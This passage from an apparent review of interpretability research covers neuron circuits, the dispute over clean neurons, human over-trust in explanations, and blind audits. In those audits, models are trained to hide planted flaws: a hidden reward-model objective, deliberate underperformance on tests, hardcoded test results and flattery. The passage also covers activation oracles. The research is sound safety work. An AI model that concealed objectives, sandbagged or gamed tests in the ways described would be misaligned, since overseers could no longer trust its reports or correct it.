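Later work has made the tests stricter. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores separately whether a circuit performs the task well and whether it behaves like the full model. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to check circuits against every activation that a small region of inputs could produce. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, test each prompt individually and compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. They use the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and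 positive otherwise, so errors cannot cancel.

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, uses together again and again. They found the most influential neurons on each of ten million prompts, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and divided the resulting network of links into groups. On new prompts, a group had to pass three tests:

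1. Removing the group changes the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
2. Keeping the group and removing the other neurons in the same layers changes it little (at most 0.2). A few neurons that matter on a large share of prompts also stay in.
3. Removing the group and those other neurons together changes it substantially.

Without the third test, a group could pass the second just because those layers hardly mattered for that prompt.

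One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-useful neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage because the others compensated, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

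The method found thousands of groups, including one that helps with multiplication. After "799 = 17 x", the intact model answers 47, but without the 42 neurons in that group it answers 43. A layer's contribution counts as explained if a small group of neurons produces it, even if nobody has described how. Of the model's 32 layers, the groups explained the contribution of at least one on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Some of the other prompts may involve computations that no small group performs, and the search may also have missed groups.

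By comparison, Korznikov and colleagues tested a circuit from their sparse model of children's stories on a single prompt. Eleven neurons were enough to complete a sentence about a hungry boy "looking for something to" with "eat", and the circuit scored 0.95 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect. One example shows that a readable circuit can exist, but not how common such circuits are.

### The dispute over clean neurons

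In October 2026 Cammarata's essay turned these technical questions into a public argument. Cammarata had started an OpenAI project that in 2023 used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of the poles in that model have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

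The two estimates use different measures, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't show how much progress there has been. For the older one, a short text had to predict how strongly a neuron was active. The newer one depends on whether the things a neuron responds to belong together, which leaves more to judgement. Cammarata argues that neurons grow like branches during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knew this history would say the neuron has one job, even though the things it detects might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

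Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold chosen, especially for weak activity. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97% when counting only strong activity, based on small samples. The essay calls all these figures preliminary and includes them partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

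Several groups had already been returning from autoencoders to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that the neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata would presumably blame flaws in AlexNet's design, as the essay does for the messy later layers of InceptionV1, another early image model. In a version of InceptionV1 retrained with ordinary modern improvements, Cammarata found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, up from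 almost none.

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a shared expert processes every token. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer, set the rest to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

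On the illustrative curve from earlier, a rise of 2.9% is equivalent to losing a little under half of the training compute, since $1.029^{20} \approx 1.8$. That is much milder than the tenfold loss from the GPT-4 autoencoder. But the autoencoder had to rebuild the activations from its own dictionary, whereas Tigges and colleagues kept 320 real neurons at their exact values, chose them after computing all 4,096, and chose a new set for every token. Their procedure doesn't require knowing what any neuron represents.

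Their other experiments do test descriptions. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Using only this description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a lenient test, because a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, the researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activity with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions worked best where a neuron was most active. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

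### A test of 23 models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep for every token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%, a figure that came from a single model. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
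| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to get through the 286,000 neurons for a single token.

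inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's own figure. The 320 neurons are 7.8% of those in the chosen experts, but if we count the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left intact, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together brings this down to 12%. The router may also make neurons look cleaner than they are. An expert that receives only certain kinds of token will contain neurons that respond only to those kinds. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

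The title overstates what the experiment shows. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each had a single, obvious job. The count also depends on the assumption that the most active neurons are the ones to keep, and a better selection rule might give a lower count. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% claim. The experiment does show that a complete explanation of one prediction would be very long, and would get longer in bigger models.

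*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, partly supports Goodfire's view. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

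### What the critics said

Some people called the essay the most important AI paper of the year, while some researchers thought it changed little. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes three of the doubters. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

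None of them is hostile to the field. Hilton's organisation tries to explain networks completely, but has not managed to do so for one with 432 parameters. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts had called the pace of innovation incredible and complained that outsiders dismiss it. Nanda's team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering, so cleaner neurons would affect the team's plans only if they changed what people can do with a model. Potts's word "hunch" fairly described the essay, which was presented as a working hypothesis, but the companion paper has since supplied experiments that others can repeat.

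Cammarata told the magazine that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that Goodfire had held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

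### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's 90% is a share of the neurons, while Hilton's 0.01% is a share of what the model does with them. To see how much these shares can differ, suppose we can correctly describe 90% of a model's neurons, and each computation uses a random selection of all the model's neurons. The chance that we can describe every neuron in a computation that uses $n$ of them is $0.9^n$.

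| Neurons in the computation | Chance that we can describe all of them |
|---|---|
| 6 | 53% |
| 42 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

For anything that uses more than about 87 neurons, the figure is below 0.01%. This calculation understates our understanding because we can often follow a computation without knowing every part, but it also overstates it by assuming that knowing each neuron's job is enough to know how the neurons work together. Hilton's figure is a rough judgement, and there is no agreed unit for counting "inner workings", but the two numbers don't contradict each other.

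Naming a neuron also doesn't tell us what it will do. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. A researcher could score well at predicting when the neuron is active and still fail to predict its effect on the answer.

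Loss depends mostly on the model's common predictions. Keeping the right 8% of neurons reproduces those well, but doesn't enable anyone to predict what the model will write in an unfamiliar situation. The simulation experiment by Tigges and colleagues comes closest to testing that ability, but it replaces one neuron at a time and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

### The unexplained remainder

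Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles (two per neuron). If 2–4% of the poles are not understood, that leaves between 66,000 and 131,000. Six neurons are enough to control the word after "an", and Yavuz needed between four and eight to change a model's preferred answer to a riddle. The poles that are not understood could include more than 10,000 groups of six. If such groups exist, most of them probably do something dull. Cammarata's estimate is not evidence that the poorly understood neurons are more dangerous than the others, but what each of them does would matter for enumerative safety.

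A small rise in loss can hide just as much. If an explanation misses a behaviour that affects one token in a million, and the loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 20 as a result, the average loss rises by only 0.000019. In a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise is 0.058, which could come from missing about 3,000 such behaviours. Weak activity that seems dispensable on average may be essential to a few of these behaviours.

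The unexplained part can also influence the model without being visible to the researchers' tool. Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, which translates internal activity into words, to interpret what neurons add. In a comment, Viswanath quotes a paper on the J-lens according to which it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity in Claude's internal processing. Viswanath then split concepts into the part that the J-lens covers and the part it doesn't, and inserted each into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The part outside the J-lens had a causal effect even though the model denied noticing it.

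How much of a network has been explained therefore depends on which texts are used to test the explanation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) lists kinds of text on which Goodfire's results might not hold: patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass safety training. People most want to know what a model will do on these inputs, but ordinary text contains few of them. The weights of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are public, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat the 320-neuron test on a collection of jailbreaks and see whether the loss still rises by only 2.9%.

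## Studies of people who are shown explanations

A partial explanation of a network does little harm to someone who knows how much it leaves out. People often misjudge this, and psychologists showed it for everyday objects long before anyone tested it on AI.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of how well people think they understand ordinary devices. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

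Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell. In versions of the study where they rated themselves after every step, their ratings dropped sharply each time, and many were shocked by their own ignorance (Ylikoski 2009, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*). Psychologists call this overestimation of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. People judge fairly accurately how well they know capital cities, film plots or recipes, so the illusion isn't ordinary overconfidence.

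The illusion is strongest for devices with visible working parts. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals drive the back wheel, and may mistake this for something they already knew. Many people who draw a bicycle from memory put the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

Keil suggested other causes. People who understand what a car's brakes do tend to assume that they also understand the brake lines and pads. They seldom have to explain such things, so they rarely find out that they can't. They also can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, as they can when they name a capital city.

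An explanation of a neural network creates similar conditions. A circuit diagram shows labeled parts, and a reader can follow the arrows between them without being able to reproduce any of the diagram later. The labels cover only the top level, and researchers have no agreed standard for a complete list of features.

The word "understand" is ambiguous as well. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. When a researcher asks about the mechanism, people may answer the easier question of whether they can use the device. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could overrate their understanding of it for the same reason.

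However, the fall in ratings is a crude measure of false confidence. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023), Meyers, Gretton and colleagues asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained, but also for the other five. In further experiments, which included a comparison group that only copied out a text, trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, still lowered people's ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A failed explanation seems to make people more modest in general, so the size of the drop doesn't show how far they had overestimated their knowledge of that device. Researchers also have to test what people can predict.

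### A test with loan applications

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues did both with an AI system in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). In the study, 107 people took part online, and another 40, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. They played private lenders on a lending website. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests, with the risk of default for each predicted by a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

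SHAP scores explained the predictions. A red cell in the table marked a detail that raised the applicant's risk above the average of 32%, and a blue cell marked one that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could load more requests, or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the inputs, and 7 meant also knowing how much each value mattered and how the inputs interacted.

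| When participants rated themselves | Online group | Moderated group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting its output for eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group got 2.7 of the eight questions right and the moderated group got 2.9, compared with 1.9 expected from guessing. The explanations made the online group more confident, but after seeing their results they were less confident than they had been before the explanations.

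This looks like false confidence, but the design can't show how much of it the explanations caused, because everyone explored them before taking the test and no one was tested after seeing only the predictions. Participants had also learned something about the model, since their answers were closer to the right ones than guesses would have been. And most people would lower their rating after getting fewer than three of the eight questions right.

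Writing an explanation led 48% of the moderated group to lower their ratings, but only 25% of the online group. The moderated group spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with 7 minutes for the online group, and had explored the explanations for more than twice as long. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to yourself corrects your confidence only if you are willing to put in the effort. That seems likely, though the groups also differed in how they were recruited and whether anyone was watching them.

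Comments from six participants who thought aloud help to explain the low scores. They tended to remember fragments, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and to overlook other inputs that had contributed, such as gender. Some assumed that increasing an input must always move the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. Each SHAP score describes one applicant, so participants had to guess how far it applied to others.

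### Easy explanations are easy to over-read

People also misread entirely accurate explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people explanations of a logistic regression or a small decision tree, models simple enough to inspect directly. The explanations took four forms: the model's structure, a map of which inputs lead to which decision, a ranking of the inputs by importance, and a counterfactual, which gives the smallest input change that would produce the desired outcome.

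For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it contained and one about something it left open. Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns that €2,000 more income would have been enough. This doesn't mean income is the most important input, since a slightly larger change to something else might also have worked, but a reader could easily think it does.

Participants understood the importance rankings and the decision maps best, and were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. They found counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure harder to understand, but were less likely to over-interpret them. The study tested only four kinds of explanation, with few statements about each, so some of this difference may come from how the statements were worded.

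People who correctly judged statements about what an explanation contained were more confident than people who got them wrong. But when the statements were about what the explanation left open, people who over-read it were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Readers therefore can't rely on feeling unsure to warn them that they have gone beyond the evidence.

If this carries over to neural networks, a feature labelled "deception" may be more likely to mislead than one with an obscure label, because people assume they already know what deception is. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits alongside it and adding other kinds of explanation to fill the gaps. For this feature, that could mean listing examples of deception that don't activate it.

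### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance, even though a bad reason might be expected to reveal a wrong answer. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations without improving the joint performance of person and AI. In another, by Jesus and colleagues, people were less accurate when shown explanations from SHAP or a similar method than when shown only the raw data.

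Showing people the whole model may not help either. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model, and showed some of them exactly how it calculated each price. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, which is the usual test of understanding, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

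Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Their participants worked with a simulated AI to solve mazes. Explanations helped when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more for a correct one. The researchers concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

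We can put this as a rough formula. If the AI is wrong with probability $p$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and a reliable check costs $c$, then checking is worthwhile when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose the AI solves a maze incorrectly one time in ten, and each wrong answer wastes five minutes of your time. Catching the errors would save you 30 seconds per maze on average, so a check is worth making only if it takes less time than that. It is reasonable to trust the AI if checking means solving the maze yourself, which takes two minutes, but to check if the explanation draws the route and you can see in five seconds whether it crosses a wall.

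An explanation helps people catch mistakes when it makes checking the answer easy enough to be worth the effort, which reconciles most of the results on over-reliance. SHAP scores for a loan request don't make checking that easy, because they don't show whether the applicant will repay.

The same reasoning is discouraging when failures are rare. If the AI is wrong once in a million uses, a five-second check is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least as much harm as losing five million seconds, or about 58 days. A catastrophe would do far more harm than that, but someone who has seen thousands of correct answers in a row may stop checking anyway.

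Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but that people disliked the most effective ones. A company that chooses designs by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective ones.

### Placebo explanations

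An explanation might also reassure people just by being there. Lukassen and colleagues report that Shymanski and colleagues (2025) tested placebo explanations, texts that look like explanations but contain nothing relevant, and found that users rated them as just as satisfying as explanations they could act on. They also cite Spillner and colleagues (2026), who found that the trust people reported did not match how much they relied on the AI. Ratings of satisfaction or trust are therefore a poor way to choose between explanations.

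Lukassen and colleagues ran their own placebo test with language models in place of human readers. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, both well behind the best models of 2026. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model turned the SHAP scores for each prediction into a short text. The judges estimated how far off the prediction was, choosing from four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The placebo was a text about a different week.

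| Text shown with the data | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another prediction | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the figures support this only weakly. Real explanations raised confidence by 0.14 points and placebos by 0.09, and the placebo effect narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, adding text to the same numerical data did not significantly raise confidence.

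The results also don't show that the texts were useless. In three of the four experiments on ordinary inputs, the judges were right 3 to 5 percentage points more often with them. With only about 60 weeks of data, differences this small could be due to chance, but the experiments could also have missed a modest real benefit.

The effect was larger when Lukassen and colleagues altered the inputs to make the household seem to have used far too little electricity in cold seasons and far too much in warm ones. The judges had to say whether each prediction was reliable, and they caught 30% of the bad predictions without a text but only 15% with one. The texts had described the distorted data as if it made sense.

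With the texts, however, the judges also raised fewer false alarms about ordinary predictions (1.7%, down from 5%). In signal detection theory, $d'$ measures how well someone distinguishes two kinds of case, separately from any general tendency to favor one answer. Calculated from these percentages, it is about 1.1 with and without the texts. The texts seem to have made the judges more willing to call any prediction reliable, without making them worse at telling good from bad. That is still dangerous if bad inputs are common or do serious harm. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, so that a fluent text can't obscure it.

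They think the gap between good writing and usefulness might be larger for human readers, but they did not test any.

### Experts and their own findings

Most participants in these studies had little training in machine learning, but in 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues interviewed and surveyed data scientists. They found that the data scientists over-trusted interpretability tools, even when the researchers had manipulated the output. According to Chromik and colleagues' summary of the study, even professionals took the tools' charts at face value and failed to use them to find problems in the data or the model.

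Expertise can make the illusion worse in a person's own subject. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that more educated people accurately judged their understanding of familiar topics but overestimated it for topics related to their college major, because they had not noticed how much detail they had forgotten.

Ylikoski hypothesizes, but doesn't show experimentally, that working scientists are prone to the same illusion. They have no expert's answer to compare their explanations with, and they rely on colleagues in other specialties whose understanding they can't test. Journals with detailed rules for reporting data and methods also have none for presenting explanations.

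*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that the illusion of understanding is strongest when a model predicts well, because people take accurate prediction as a sign that they know the cause. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most likely, but he also gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers for slight variants of the problem. Similarly, a circuit that reproduces a network's answers on one set of prompts may fail to reproduce them on another.

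Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, takes a milder view, arguing that all explanations are incomplete and that scientists who treat theirs as provisional are aware of the limits of what they know. Heck recommends formal models and preregistration, which means recording a prediction or an analysis plan before seeing the results. Interpretability researchers are well placed to preregister because they can write down what they expect an ablation to do and how sure they are, then run it, often within minutes. Few other scientists can test their explanations with so little time and effort.

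None of these studies tests whether interpretability researchers overestimate their understanding of their own findings. The models were far simpler than a language model, and the explanations were mostly scores for inputs, not features or circuits. The effect could be stronger or weaker with large networks. Explanations of these networks are harder to check, but people may also be more willing to admit that they don't understand something so complicated.

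The way researchers report success is at least a reason for concern. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their circuit graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ylikoski would call this satisfaction a sense of understanding. The feeling is useful because people rely on it to judge when they know enough to stop looking. But if it comes too early, researchers will stop while part of the mechanism is still missing.

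In a direct test, researchers who had just published a circuit and others who had only the model would predict the results of new interventions. A related test is the blind audit, in which expert teams look for a flaw that somebody has planted in a model. It tests whether experts can reach a correct conclusion that they don't know in advance.

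## Blind audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers often call a blind audit an auditing game. The organisers plant the flaw themselves, so they know the right answer in advance, which is almost never the case when researchers explain an ordinary model. An auditor who gives a convincing account of a flaw the model doesn't have will therefore fail.

An auditor can also find the flaw without understanding the model's internals, by talking to the model or searching its training data. To see what interpretability contributes, the organisers have to compare auditors who have interpretability tools with auditors who don't.

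### A hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the planting worked in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a scientific paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, but another was an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

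*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. It is also doubtful how much interpretability contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained written descriptions of the flaw.

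People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may have been just a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In another audit game in 2025, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly in tests.

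### Fifty-six flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their flaw from conversations that displayed it, and half from documents that described it. Many revealed their flaw when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

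The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model much less capable than the best models of late 2026. It could chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted flaw. Each combination of model and tool had 16 audits.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Successful audits |
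|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The suspect continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The suspect must begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the methods in the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote many different prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these methods did no better than chat.

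Five of the tools used the suspect's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

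Internal tools did help with some flaws. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. An agent that could only chat with the model discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent succeeded in 8. However, it succeeded in 15 when prompting with a helper model.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

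Agents sometimes failed even when their tools produced the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are closely related to the flaw, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic over a conversation. Records of test conversations showed this plainly, but agents misread it as flattery.

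A tool can also take attention away from something better. Agents that read the test records questioned the audited model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found one flaw, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they found another, an excessive concern for animal welfare, in only 37, compared with 60. Models whose activations had been pushed towards honesty often reported flaws they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating these.

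Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. It matters for any evaluation that scores a tool by whether its output contains a clue, because someone who already knows the flaw will easily recognise the clue, while an auditor has to think of the right hypothesis among thousands.

### Activation oracles

A verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary language. Verbalisers are meant to make auditing easier by giving the auditor sentences instead of features. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers that answer questions. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At those tokens, researchers take the activations they want to ask about and add them to the oracle's own.

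The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions a chatbot received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle has to name the words just before or after the place where the activations came from.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty of these were trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word never appeared in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it. But it was still wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess without expressing doubt.

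Many other tests don't show that a verbaliser reads anything from the activations beyond the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a language model only the text, and the model matched or beat the verbalisers on common tests. An oracle that can reconstruct the nearby words from the activations can answer most questions about those words as any reader would, which researchers call text inversion.

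In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) designed a test that an oracle can't pass by text inversion. They gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its reasoning. The words in each comparison were identical, but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 cases. It reported missing information in 59% of cases where nothing was missing, and it never correctly identified what was missing.

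Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think that some of the other poor results from this study came from the way it scored answers. Their oracle tended to answer "no" to everything, so it was right only 50% of the time on a test of whether a model was giving in to a user's opinion. But 83% of the time, it gave "yes" a higher probability for a case where the model had given in than for a case where it hadn't. The oracle had therefore picked up some information about the model's state that was missing from its yes-or-no answers.

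*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides better evidence that verbalisers read activations. It applied one verbaliser, unchanged, to three copies of a model that had each learned a different secret word. The copies processed the same text, but the verbaliser gave a different answer for each.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle can train only on questions whose answers somebody knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, a second model, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat h$. Training rewards both parts for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the usual score is the share of variation they recover,

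$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The paragraphs can get a high score without being true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "cat" whenever the activation represents a dog, and "dog" whenever it represents a cat. The reconstructor trains alongside it and learns to read "cat" as dog and "dog" as cat, so together they rebuild every activation perfectly from descriptions that are always wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a good reconstruction shows that a description has enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is correct.

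Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information probably wasn't hidden in the exact wording. These checks wouldn't detect the swapped animals, however, because a swap of "cat" and "dog" would survive translation.

Something like the swap does occur. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) used artificial data for which the truth was known, and found that standard training consistently produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In a released verbaliser for a small Qwen model, the reconstruction depended on as few as about 2% of the specific claims, so the rest could be false without lowering the score.

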